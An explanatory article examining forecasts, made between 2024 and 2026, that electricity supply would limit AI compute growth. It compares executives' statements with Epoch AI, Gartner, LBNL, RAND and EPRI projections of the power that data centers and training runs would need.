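# Forecasts that electric power would limit AI growth, and how they fared

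## What it means for power to be the limit

Companies train and run large AI models in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips and the equipment to power and cool them. The largest draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. From 2024 on, technology executives, analysts and researchers predicted that the supply of electricity would limit how fast companies could add computing for AI sooner than the supply of chips would. Some expected this in 2025, others between 2027 and 2030.

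Forecasts of AI progress often assume that the computation used to train the leading models will keep growing about fourfold a year, the rate that the research institute Epoch AI reported in 2024. If limited electricity slows that growth, the abilities that forecasters expect from larger training runs will come later or will have to come from better algorithms.

### From one chip to a gigawatt

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. Engineers measure a large data center's power in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, and its energy in gigawatt-hours (GWh). A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year, or 8,760 hours, uses 8,760 GWh. Epoch AI estimates that a million US homes draw roughly 1 GW. The predictions are mostly about power. A grid can produce ample energy over a year and still run short of power on a hot August afternoon,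 when air conditioners are on and the data center also needs its full gigawatt.

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated maximum of 700 W. The processors, memory and network links in the same server also draw power, as do the switches and storage machines that serve the whole cluster. Cooling and electrical losses add to the total. Epoch AI estimated that total from an Nvidia reference design in which 1,016 H100s and their supporting hardware draw 1.4 megawatts (MW, millions of watts), about 1.96 times the rating of the chips alone. Multiplying by 1.2 to account for cooling and losses gives about 1,650 W per chip, which Epoch rounded to 1,700 W. At 1,700 W per chip, 1 GW supports roughly 590,000 H100s.

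Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) reached nearly the same figure in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. They counted 1,389 W per H100 before cooling and, in their example, multiplied that by 1.25 for cooling and losses to get 1,736 W. Newer chips draw more power, but the ratio of total power to the chip's own rating has stayed about the same. Nvidia's GB200 system uses 1,200 W per chip, according to SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI estimates that total power for that generation is 2.44 times the chip's rating. A gigawatt can therefore power only about 340,000 of the newer chips. Each does much more computation than an H100, so analysts measure mixed fleets in H100-equivalents, which are the fleet's total computing speed divided by the speed of one H100.

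One site can have three different, correct power figures. Patel and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,480 H100s, which needs 28.4 MW of IT capacity, the power available to the computing equipment. With cooling and losses at full load, its facility power is about 35.6 MW. But the machines run at perhaps 80% of their maximum over the year, so the average draw from the grid is also about 28.4 MW, or 249 GWh a year. The same gaps appear at national scale. In mid-2026 Epoch AI counted 99 AI data centers with 15.7 GW of IT capacity and 20.4 GW of facility power, and put typical average use at 60–80% of capacity. Anyone who compares a forecast of IT capacity with a measurement of facility power will be off by nearly a third.

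### The inputs that must arrive together

A working AI chip needs two supply chains to finish at about the same time. The first produces the hardware. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading AI chips, makes the processors on silicon wafers. Memory makers such as SK Hynix supply high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit (TSMC's process is called CoWoS), and server makers then build the finished chips into racks.

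The other chain provides a place to run the machine. A developer puts up a building with cooling, and a substation steps the grid's high voltage down to a level the building can use. The utility or grid operator has to study, approve and build the grid connection, and a power plant has to generate the electricity. Developers can do without the connection for a while by generating power on site, but that requires either turbines, which have waiting lists, or solar panels and batteries.

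People who talk about a shortage of "power" may mean a shortage of power plants, grid connections, substations or even buildings. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in. Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) reported that he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings ready to take the machines. His complaint was partly about power and partly about finishing buildings close enough to it, so a new power plant two states away would not have helped him.

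### Binding constraints

The binding constraint on output is the only input that would raise output now if there were more of it.

Suppose a company is receiving chips that need 3 GW in total but has only 2 GW of live power in finished buildings. It can run 2 GW of chips, and the rest, about 590,000 H100s, sit in a warehouse. Each additional megawatt the utility supplies would let the company run about 590 more chips, but receiving more chips without more power would not increase its computing capacity.

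If the company instead had 3 GW of live power and chips for only 2 GW, it would still run 2 GW of chips, but a gigawatt of powered buildings would stand empty. Another megawatt would be of no use for now, while 590 more chips could run as soon as technicians installed them. If the company had 3 GW of power and enough chips to use it all, it would have to buy more of both to grow.

Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce input its shadow price. For power, it can be far higher than the price of electricity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of an AI data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, and its breakdown implies that about $20 billion of that is for servers and networking. If that hardware stays useful for five years, a gigawatt of it loses about $4 billion in value during a year of sitting unused. A year of electricity for the same gigawatt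 costs about $0.7 billion at the 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour that Patel and colleagues used. A company whose hardware would otherwise sit idle should therefore be willing to pay several times the normal rate for power that arrives a year sooner.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of powering data centers at locations across the continental United States. It adds the value of the computing a company forgoes while waiting for power to the ordinary cost of energy. Off-grid solar panels and batteries on a direct-current system were rarely the cheapest option on energy cost alone. With the lost computing included, they were the cheapest of the modeled options in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas plants could be ready sooner. The size of the effect depends on the value of an hour of a chip's time, which the modelers had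 to assume.

The example above simplifies by treating each chip's need for power as fixed, but operators have some room to change it. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes one way to do this. Operators set each chip's power limit below its maximum, accept a small loss of speed, and fit more chips into the same supply. Some of a power shortage will therefore show up as slower chips rather than idle ones.

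### Four claims in one phrase

"Power is the bottleneck" can mean at least four things, and people often offer evidence for one of them as if it supported another.

The broadest claim is that the country generates too little electricity. US power plants produced an average of 477 GW in 2023 from about 1,200 GW of installed capacity, though wind and sunlight vary and all of that capacity can't be used at once. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), AI used only a few percent of annual US electricity in mid-2026, less than air conditioning. Any national shortage would therefore come in the future or during the hours of highest demand. Particular regions could run short well before the country does.

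A narrower claim is that electricity cannot reach the sites in time. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of more than five years for a grid connection in some regions, and four to seven years for new gas turbines. Transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers often have backlogs of several years as well. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (2026) points out that a data center can be ready to operate long before its connection is. Utilities now receive single requests for 1 GW or more. One gigawatt is only about 0.2% of average US generation, but it is an enormous load for the local power lines.

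Others mean the power available to a training run at one site. Ostrovsky notes that the largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, while training a leading model could take 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 4–16 GW for the largest runs in 2030. But developers can split a run among several data centers linked by fiber-optic cable. Google trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data center. The power available at one site therefore limits a training run only if splitting the run would be too slow or too expensive.

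The last claim is that power runs out before chips do. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that power would be the first constraint to bind. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) says electricity has already overtaken chips as the main limit on AI development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that energy will probably not stop the growth of computing before 2030. Power can be the main limit on growth without stopping it. If the supply of chips would have allowed computing to grow fivefold in a year and the supply of power only fourfold, power is the binding constraint, but the fourfold trend continues.

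| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little generation nationally | Grid operators in most regions turn large users away because no plant can serve them | Generation keeps up with demand, or plants have spare output at peak hours while data centers wait for connections |
| Delivery to sites is too slow | Finished buildings wait for a substation or a grid connection | Most sites get power on schedule, from the grid or from their own plants |
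| Too little power at one site for one training run | A developer shrinks a run because no campus can power it and splitting it fails | A campus powers the whole run, or a split run works about as well |
| Power binds before chips | Chips pile up unused while developers compete for powered space | Powered halls stand empty while chip makers ration orders |

### How to test them

Development economists have a similar problem when they ask what holds back a poor country where credit, roads, skills and electricity all seem scarce. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) sets out a method for finding the constraint that matters most, called the binding constraint. According to *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021), when an input is binding, its price should be high, output should rise when more of it becomes available,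 firms should be spending money to get around the shortage, and firms that need little of it should do better than those that need a lot. Santos and Hani add that an input binds only if it is scarcer than the others it works with. Evidence about power alone therefore can't show that power is the binding constraint.

The most direct evidence of whether power limits AI would be idle chips or idle powered buildings, but such evidence is hard to interpret. Some delay between buying a chip and running it is normal, and Epoch AI assumes about three months. For most sites, Epoch estimates the number of chips from the power capacity, so its figures for a site cannot reveal a mismatch between the two. Comparing national or global totals can also mislead. Epoch estimates that the chips the main makers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load, yet the 99 data centers it tracked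 in mid-2026 had only 20.4 GW. This does not show that 10 GW of chips were in storage, because Epoch's list leaves out many sites. In December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing, and the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

Power can be the limit even when no chips sit idle. A company that knows it will have 2 GW next year will order chips for 2 GW, so unused chips pile up only when a power shortage is unexpected.

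A dated forecast was wrong if capacity passes a level that the forecaster thought power would rule out. A shortfall is more ambiguous, because a lack of memory chips, money or customers would also cause one. The causes of delay therefore matter as much as the amount. A late project supports the claim about delivery if the last input to arrive was a substation rather than the servers. Developers' own explanations deserve some caution, because it is easier to tell investors that the utility is slow than that a customer is missing.

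Prices can show how scarce an input is even when nothing sits idle, but the price of electricity is a poor guide. Santos and Hani cite it as a price that subsidies and outages can make meaningless. In the United States, state commissions oversee what utilities charge, which limits how far a data center can outbid other customers, and rates may stay the same even when the wait for power is five years. A better guide is the premium companies pay to get power early, whether to a landlord with a live connection or to a turbine maker. But even a large premium is weak evidence that power limits growth first if chips and memory are also getting more expensive.

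## What executives and analysts said, 2024 to 2026

Before anyone could measure whether power was limiting AI, most of the evidence came from people who bought chips, sold them or studied the companies that did. They had information that outsiders lacked, such as whether a leased building was ready for its servers, but most of them also had a financial interest in the answer.

### Warnings in early 2024

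Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, gave one of the first warnings, in January 2024 at Davos. He said that AI would use far more power than people expected, and that supplying it would take a breakthrough such as nuclear fusion or much cheaper solar power and storage. His forecast was about how much electricity the world can generate, and he gave no date for it. Altman had personally invested $375 million in Helion, a fusion company.

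Months later, in September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI wanted US government support for data centers of 5 GW each, about the output of five nuclear reactors. Altman and other AI executives had met officials at the White House two weeks earlier. The request means that OpenAI stood to gain if officials believed the warning, but it doesn't show that the warning was insincere, because a company that really expected to run short of power would lobby in the same way.

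At the Bosch Connected World conference in early 2024, Elon Musk said that the AI computing coming online was growing tenfold every six months. He predicted that the next shortage would be of transformers, which step down the grid's voltage, followed by a shortage of electricity. By 2025, he said, operators would be unable to "find enough electricity to run all the chips". Musk had business interests in both AI and energy, since his company xAI was buying AI chips and Tesla sells batteries and solar equipment.

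Patel and colleagues answered Musk in March 2024, in the SemiAnalysis article that supplied some of the power figures above. They called his assessment "not exactly accurate" and objected mainly to his growth rate. From their tracking of packaging, high-bandwidth memory and server production, they estimated that total AI computing capacity had grown 50–60% a quarter since early 2023, or by a factor of 5 to 6.6 a year. Musk's rate would give a factor of 100 a year, which would quickly overwhelm almost any grid. They wrote that packaging and memory were not growing fast enough for that.

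Yet Patel and colleagues also called Musk "mostly right" about the physical limits, and their subtitle described gigawatt ambitions as limited by data centers, not chips. The two positions are consistent if the limit was about to change. They expected chip production to improve during 2024, which would leave companies that had been slow to prepare with chips and nowhere to put them.

Much of the shortage that Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis described came from inadequate wiring and cooling inside data centers, which more generation would not have fixed. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kW, while most rented data centers could supply and cool only about 12 kW per rack. To fit two or three servers into a rack, an operator had to leave other racks empty. Patel and colleagues also warned of "a real power crunch coming soon", though they expected the United States to respond more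 flexibly than Europe. SemiAnalysis sells its data-center research to subscribers, so it had a commercial interest in the subject, but its view changed, and by 2026 it was describing a shortage of silicon.

In the spring of 2024, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned that there was not enough energy for new generative AI services. Amazon was already buying access to power. Patel and colleagues noted that it had paid $650 million for a nuclear-powered campus planned for 1,000 MW, although only the first building, of 48 MW, was likely to open soon.

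Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that spring that the shortage of GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes, was easing. Companies were now willing to invest huge sums, he said, but they would run into energy constraints before more spending stopped being worthwhile. He said Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Nobody had yet built a 1 GW data center, and he said the first was "not going to be next year".

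DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, reported that Zuckerberg had confirmed energy as the largest bottleneck, which overstated what he said. He had compared energy with money, and had described the chip shortage as easing rather than over. Meta also lacked space for a reason unrelated to utilities. In late 2022 it scrapped data centers under development to redesign them for AI. Patel and colleagues judged its old design the worst of any hyperscaler's for power density.

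Zuckerberg also complained that energy is heavily regulated and that new plants and transmission lines take many years. He may well have been right, but Meta would benefit from faster permits.

### Nadella's unused chips

Satya Nadella's remark about chips he could not plug in is the best-known statement that a power shortage was already holding back a large buyer. He made it in a joint interview with Altman on the Bg2 podcast, recorded on October 30, 2025, the day after Microsoft's earnings call. The host, Brad Gerstner, had asked about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that there was virtually no chance of a computing glut in the next two or three years.

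Nadella replied that supply and demand were hard to predict, and that the biggest issue was power and "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power". Without finished buildings, he said, "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory", and he added, "In fact, that is my problem today." He said he lacked warm shells, meaning finished buildings with power, and that the supply of chips was not the issue.

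Nadella seems to have meant that Microsoft had at least some chips waiting for a place to run, though "that" could refer to the lack of buildings, with the chips in storage as its likely result. He did not say how many chips were involved, how much power was missing, where the problem was, or how long the chips had waited. His words would fit a few thousand servers held up for a month, which would be a normal delay, or several hundred thousand chips held up for half a year.

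The coverage was less careful than Nadella's remark about Microsoft. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* turned the remark into a flat statement that Microsoft could not install all the GPUs in its inventory, but included no confirmation or count from the company. AFP's *The AI revolution has a power problem* (2025) extended it to American tech giants in general, saying they had the money and the chips but not the power.

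Redmond Magazine suggested that a lack of power explained why Microsoft had slowed its data-center construction earlier in 2025. But the slowdown could itself have left Microsoft with too few finished buildings when its chips arrived, even if the utility was on time. Nadella said in the interview that he and Altman had not been very good at projecting demand. If that was the reason, the chips were idle because of a planning mistake, and the grid had little to do with it.

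Nadella had something to gain from this answer. Gerstner had asked about a glut, and investors would be reassured to hear that customers were waiting and only the buildings were late. But admitting that expensive hardware was losing value in storage was also embarrassing, which makes his account more believable, and I would be surprised if he had invented it.

### Wei's customers, and Musk again

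On an earnings call in January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he had asked cloud providers, who buy from TSMC's customers, about the electricity for all the data centers they were planning. They told him they had started working on power five or six years earlier. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes him as saying they told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should solve that before worrying about anything else. Wei added that TSMC had looked into turbines, nuclear plants, racks and cooling, and that everything was fine so far.

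Wei was repeating what unnamed cloud providers had told him, and a provider that wants more chips has nothing to gain by telling TSMC that it might be unable to power them. The dates are also odd, because five or six years before January 2026 was 2020 or 2021, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The providers can hardly have been planning then for AI on its present scale, though they may have secured land and grid connections for ordinary growth and used them for AI later.

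Wei had a strong reason to get the answer right. TSMC planned capital spending of $52–56 billion in 2026, up from $41 billion in 2025, and he admitted he was nervous about it. If customers ran out of power, TSMC would be left with factories whose chips nobody could use. He said he had spent three or four months checking that the demand was real. But he was also defending the spending to shareholders, and saying that customers needed more chips than TSMC could make helped justify it. New factories take two to three years to build, so he expected the money to add almost no output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029.

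Nadella and Wei could both have been right. Nadella meant chips Microsoft already had in the autumn of 2025, while the cloud providers Wei asked wanted chips that TSMC had yet to make. A company can lack buildings for the chips it has now and still need more chips for the buildings it will open next year. Wei also may not have asked Microsoft.

Musk agreed with Nadella and went further. At Davos, also in January 2026, he said that the industry would soon be making more chips than it could switch on, perhaps later that year, except in China. He had made the same prediction in 2024, but for about a year earlier. By 2026 he had another interest in it, because SpaceX was promoting solar-powered data centers in orbit, which look more attractive when electricity is harder to get on the ground.

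### What companies told investors

On earnings calls in late October 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all said that demand for computing exceeded what they could supply. Stratechery quotes all four and concludes that TSMC was limiting supply. It argues that TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as the cloud companies' spending began rising sharply, and that factories not started then could not produce chips in 2025.

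That explains well why chips would be scarce, but the four statements don't show that chips were the scarcest input, because none of them specifies what was missing. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, mentioned faster server deployment and faster data-center construction together. Nadella blamed buildings and power a day after Microsoft's call, and the Stratechery article doesn't address his remark.

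By July 2026 the companies were talking more about components. Jassy raised Amazon's planned capital spending for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, citing mainly the higher cost of memory chips, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). He said even that would not buy enough capacity to meet the year's demand. The higher price is a sign that memory was scarce, but Jassy did not say that Amazon had data halls that had power but stood empty for lack of memory.

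Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, reported that Microsoft was rationing chips, with its own Copilot assistant getting them ahead of customers of Azure, its cloud service. This looks like a reversal of Nadella's position nine months earlier but may not be, because a company short of powered buildings would also have to ration the chips it can run. Microsoft was gaining powered space, though, and officials said that it had added another gigawatt in the quarter and doubled its capacity in two years (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

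The earnings calls of October 2026 also left open whether chips or power was the tighter limit. Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that pace Amazon would install about 2.3 million chips in a year. If each needed as much total power as one of Nvidia's GB200 chips, about 2.9 kW, they would require 6.6 GW. The real figure will differ, because Amazon also installs chips of its own design. Amazon must still have been getting large amounts of both chips and power, but Jassy's remark does not show which would have run out first had Amazon tried to go faster. He had already said that capacity was booked for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*).

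Microsoft's capital spending for the quarter was $45.2 billion, less than analysts had predicted, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed the shortfall partly to delays in capacity that other companies were due to deliver. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, also quoted her as saying that demand still exceeded supply. A supplier of finished computing capacity can be late because of a substation, a construction crew or a shipment of servers, so the delays don't show that power in particular was the cause. A year earlier, Microsoft's executives had expected to be short of capacity until at least June 2026, as Foley (2025) noted in *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*, and the shortage lasted beyond that date.

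Investors were worrying about cash. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after expenses and investment, was minus $42.4 billion over the previous twelve months, and Meta's had turned negative for the quarter. In 2024 Zuckerberg had expected energy to limit companies before money did. As of October 2026 Amazon still planned to spend significantly more in 2027, but it had become plausible that money, rather than power or chips, would be the next limit.

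### How the claims could fail

Some of these statements could turn out plainly false, while others are too loose for events to contradict them.

| Speaker and date | Period the claim covers | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2024 | No deadline | AI's growth stalls until fusion or far cheaper solar power and storage arrives |
| Musk, early 2024 | 2025 | Operators across the industry hold chips they cannot power |
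| Patel and colleagues, March 2024 | From 2024, with no end date | Companies have chips but wait for space to run them |
| Jassy, spring 2024 | The time of speaking | Cloud companies turn away AI work for lack of electricity |
| Zuckerberg, spring 2024 | 2025, for the dated part | No data center reaches 1 GW that year |
| Nadella, autumn 2025 | The time of speaking | Microsoft has chips in storage for want of powered buildings |
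| Wei, January 2026 | 2026 and 2027, easing from 2028 | Cloud companies have powered space and wait for chips |
| Musk, January 2026 | Possibly by the end of 2026 | The industry makes more chips than operators can switch on |

Zuckerberg's dated claim is the easiest to check, because it requires only the opening date of one site. But it would come true if anything kept a gigawatt campus from opening in 2025, including a lack of chips or interest. Musk's first prediction names the cause, but checking it would require inventories that companies don't publish. Nadella's remark supports Musk's prediction, but it comes from only one large buyer, and Musk was talking about everyone.

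### Who gains, and what a buyer can know

Turbine makers, power producers and landlords with a live grid connection can charge more if people believe that power is scarce. Technology companies can use the same belief to ask for public help. Tom's Hardware reported that by late 2025 OpenAI was calling on the federal government to build 100 GW of generation a year, equal to about 8% of the country's existing capacity, as a strategic asset in the race with China.

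A belief that silicon is scarce helps TSMC and Nvidia defend their prices and makes their customers order early. Amazon has begun to share their interest in that belief. It intends to sell its Trainium AI chips outside its own cloud by the end of 2027, according to 鲍's account of the October call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Chipmakers can also profit from a power shortage, because a customer with a fixed number of megawatts should be willing to pay more for a chip that does more computing per watt.

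Motives aside, a buyer is a reliable source on what it lacks this quarter. Nadella would know whether Microsoft had servers waiting for a building, but he would know much less about Google or Meta. A power shortage at one company limits the whole industry only if the other buyers have no powered space to spare. If Microsoft can't run 50,000 chips but another company has powered space for them, Nvidia can send its next shipment to that company, and total computing grows as fast as before.

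The main shortage can also change faster than anyone can build. A company may be short of chips in one quarter and of buildings in the next, because it ordered them at different times based on different guesses about demand. An executive's report of a current shortage is therefore weak evidence about 2028 or 2030, when power plants and chip factories that companies are now planning could be running.

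## Forecasts that calculated when power would run short

To calculate a shortage, a forecaster needs to estimate both how much power AI developers will want in a given year and how much they will be able to get. Most well-known forecasts from 2024 to 2026 estimate only demand. In August 2024 Epoch AI published both estimates, along with a matching one for chips, and concluded that power was likely to limit AI growth first. It also published its assumptions, so anyone can redo the arithmetic and see what the conclusion depends on.

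### The power needed for a 2030 training run

Epoch AI examined whether developers could keep making their largest training runs about four times bigger each year until 2030. It measured a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta had recently trained on 16,000 H100 chips with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 1,700 W per chip, that cluster needed 27 MW. Six more years of growth would bring the largest run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times the size of Llama's.

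The power needed would grow much less than 5,000-fold. AI chips had been getting about 28% more efficient each year, which Epoch projected to a fourfold gain by 2030. It expected another doubling from a switch to 8-bit numbers, because an H100 handles them twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Training runs had also been getting about 20% longer each year. If that continued, a run in 2030 would last three times as long as Llama's 72 days and would need only a third of the power at any moment. Together these gains come to 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, so the run would need:

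5,000 ÷ 24 × 27 MW ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch rounded this to 6 GW. Developers control the length of the run more directly than the other assumptions, and a company racing its rivals may not want to wait seven months for a model. Completing the same training in 72 days would require about 17 GW.

### The power available to one developer

Epoch estimated supply only for the United States. It put the capacity of all US data centers at about 40 GW and assumed this would grow 15% a year, in line with forecasts by utilities and Goldman Sachs, to about 90 GW by 2030. Non-AI uses such as ordinary cloud computing accounted for about 37 GW of the original 40, and at 8% growth a year they would need 60 GW by 2030. That would leave 30 GW for AI, ten times the 3 GW it had at the end of 2023.

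Several companies would have to share the 30 GW. Epoch's best guess was that the largest would have a third of it and could devote 80% of that to a new training run. That is 26% of the total, or about 8 GW, spread over data centers in several regions. Epoch expected developers to get 1–5 GW on a single campus.

By these central estimates, a training run on trend would need 6 GW in 2030, and the best-supplied developer would have 8 GW. Epoch named power as the first constraint, but it did not predict a shortage before 2030 for a developer who kept up the fourfold growth. Power would stop a developer who wanted to grow faster than that, or who could not split the run among several sites. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites the calculation as a reason to think power will not limit growth at the current rate.

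The 8 GW was very uncertain, with an 80% confidence interval of 2 to 45 GW. One reason is that AI's portion is what remains after subtracting one large number from another, so a modest change in the growth of the total makes a big difference to the remainder. The table below repeats Epoch's calculation with other growth rates and keeps non-AI uses at 60 GW. (Epoch rounded the 15% row to 90, 30 and 8 GW.)

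| Yearly growth of all US data-center capacity | Total in 2030 | Left for AI | One developer's 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 GW | 11 GW | 3 GW |
| 15% | 93 GW | 33 GW | 8 GW |
| 20% | 119 GW | 59 GW | 15 GW |
| 30% | 193 GW | 133 GW | 35 GW |

The 15% was also low by recent standards. According to SemiAnalysis data that Epoch cited, North American capacity had grown by about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023, and companies planned to expand it by 32% a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch relied instead on what utilities and analysts expected. But a utility bases its forecast on the customers it expects, and it may be able to supply more if more customers come. Epoch acknowledged this and called its estimate "arguably conservative". It also quoted Georgia Power, which said in 2022 that it would need 17 times more electricity than it had forecast 18 months earlier.

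Besides the waits already described for grid connections and transformers, new transmission lines typically took about ten years to complete. Epoch couldn't tell how far spending more would shorten these delays, so it assumed that supply would not exceed the existing forecasts.

### Why power ranked ahead of chips

Epoch expected AI chip production to grow by 30–100% a year, roughly as fast as TSMC was expanding advanced packaging and memory makers were expanding high-bandwidth memory. Silicon wafers did not look scarce, because the H100s projected for 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometer capacity. After dividing the world's chips among developers, Epoch estimated that one developer could have 100 million H100-equivalents for a training run in 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

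If chips in 2030 were four times as efficient as the H100, each H100-equivalent would need about 425 W, and 100 million of them would need about 43 GW. That is more than five times the 8 GW Epoch expected one developer to have, so power would become a limit before chip supply did. At the low end of the range, 20 million H100-equivalents would need only 8.5 GW, and the two limits would be reached at almost the same point.

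The ranking depends most on how fast total data-center capacity grows. For one developer to get 43 GW as its 26% share, US data centers would need about 165 GW for AI. Adding 60 GW for other uses gives 225 GW, which would require growth of 33% a year from 2024. Epoch thought 10–30% was achievable, so chips would limit growth before power did only if capacity grew slightly faster than the top of that range or chip production fell short of Epoch's median. Companies were already planning growth of 32% a year for the next two years, but keeping up that pace for six years would be much harder.

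The ranking also depends on geography, because Epoch compared chips made for the entire world with power available in the United States alone. It noted that China had installed more than a terawatt (1,000 GW) of generation in a decade and that power was easier to secure in the United Arab Emirates. A US developer that could train abroad would have access to the same chips and more power. Export controls and security concerns limit that option, rather than a shortage of electricity.

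Epoch ranked power first among the constraints but thought it "may be more malleable" than chip manufacturing, because the energy industry is less concentrated and US companies had added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. Epoch expected that suppliers could add 100 GW if they planned three to five years ahead, and that developers could afford it.

A teaching model from a Stanford course repeats this ranking without its qualifications. It uses inputs credited to Epoch, with energy capacity growing by 15% a year and chip production by 45%, and identifies energy as the bottleneck because it grows more slowly. But the slower-growing input is the scarcer one only if there is no spare capacity to begin with. The 15% also matches Epoch's growth rate for all US data center capacity. In Epoch's calculation, the part available to AI grows by about 47% a year, slightly faster than chip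 production in the model.

### Aschenbrenner and Gartner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a much larger estimate in *Situational Awareness* (2024), two months before Epoch's report. He extrapolated the largest training cluster from about 100 MW in 2024 to 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. The 2030 cluster would use more than a fifth of US electricity production. He thought power was probably the biggest constraint on supply and that chips would be a smaller one.

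His 100 GW is about 18 times Epoch's estimate for the same year. Part of the difference is that he started with a cluster almost four times as large as the one that trained Llama. The rest is that he projected power would rise 1,000-fold in six years, while Epoch projected a rise of about 200-fold, mainly because it expected longer training runs and more efficient arithmetic.

Aschenbrenner did consider supply, and he was more optimistic about it than one would expect from his numbers. He argued that US natural gas could power even the 100 GW cluster if companies drilled the wells and built the plants, and that the real obstacles were climate commitments and regulation. He therefore forecast that power would be the hardest input to obtain, but that the country could obtain it.

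In November 2024, the research firm Gartner gave an earlier date. *Gartner Predicts Power Shortages Will Restrict 40% of AI Data Centers By 2027* projected that the servers being added for AI would need 500 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2027, 2.6 times the 2023 level and an average of 57 GW. It said utilities would be unable to expand fast enough.

Gartner's 40% forecast would be hard to check even in 2027. Gartner said that power availability would constrain these data centers operationally, which could mean running at half their intended load or canceling a small extension. The announcement also gave no estimate of power supply to compare with the 500 TWh, so readers cannot work out how Gartner got from that figure to the 40%.

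### Forecasts based on chip production

In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, published one of the most widely cited demand forecasts. It used projections of chip shipments to estimate that all US data centers, AI or otherwise, would use 6.7–12% of the country's electricity in 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, gives the corresponding capacity as 74–132 GW.

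A month later Pilz and colleagues made a similar projection in *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025), written for RAND, a policy research organization. They estimated that AI data centers had 10.7 GW of capacity worldwide at the start of 2025. They used a growth rate of 70% a year for chip production, which EPRI traces to Epoch's 2024 report. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) quotes their projection for 2028 as 117 GW.

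EPRI applied the same 70% annual growth rate but got only 140 GW by 2030, apparently because it applied the rate to a different quantity. Pilz and colleagues expected new chips to add about 10 GW in 2025. If that yearly addition grows by 70% a year, the total reaches 116 GW at the end of 2028 and about 200 GW at the end of 2029. EPRI instead applied the 70% to the total, starting from 10 GW. But Epoch's 70% was a rate for chip production, and the total grows faster than production when most chips are new, so EPRI's figure is too low for the assumption behind it.

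Forecasts like these multiply the number of chips that manufacturers are expected to make by the power each chip needs. They assume that every chip will have power, so the supply of chips limits growth. This is a sensible way to estimate how much power utilities may have to provide, but it can't show that power will run short before chips do.

EPRI and Epoch used another method for the largest training runs. They divided the growth in training computation by the growth in efficiency and in the length of runs:

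4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6

The 1.42 and 1.15 are midpoints of the ranges EPRI and Epoch used. Power for the largest run would grow about 2.6-fold a year from around 100 MW in early 2025. Allowing for uncertainty in all three rates, they projected 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, though they thought the high end was less likely to be achievable. Epoch's earlier figure of 6 GW falls inside the 2030 range. The new range extends much higher partly because EPRI and Epoch expected training runs to lengthen more slowly than before, by 10–20% a year, since developers would not want to fall behind competitors.

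Unlike the 2024 report, this study did not estimate how much power developers could get, so its 4–16 GW range is a forecast of what they would need if the trend continued. It describes 10 GW runs as possibly infeasible by 2030, even if developers split them among sites.

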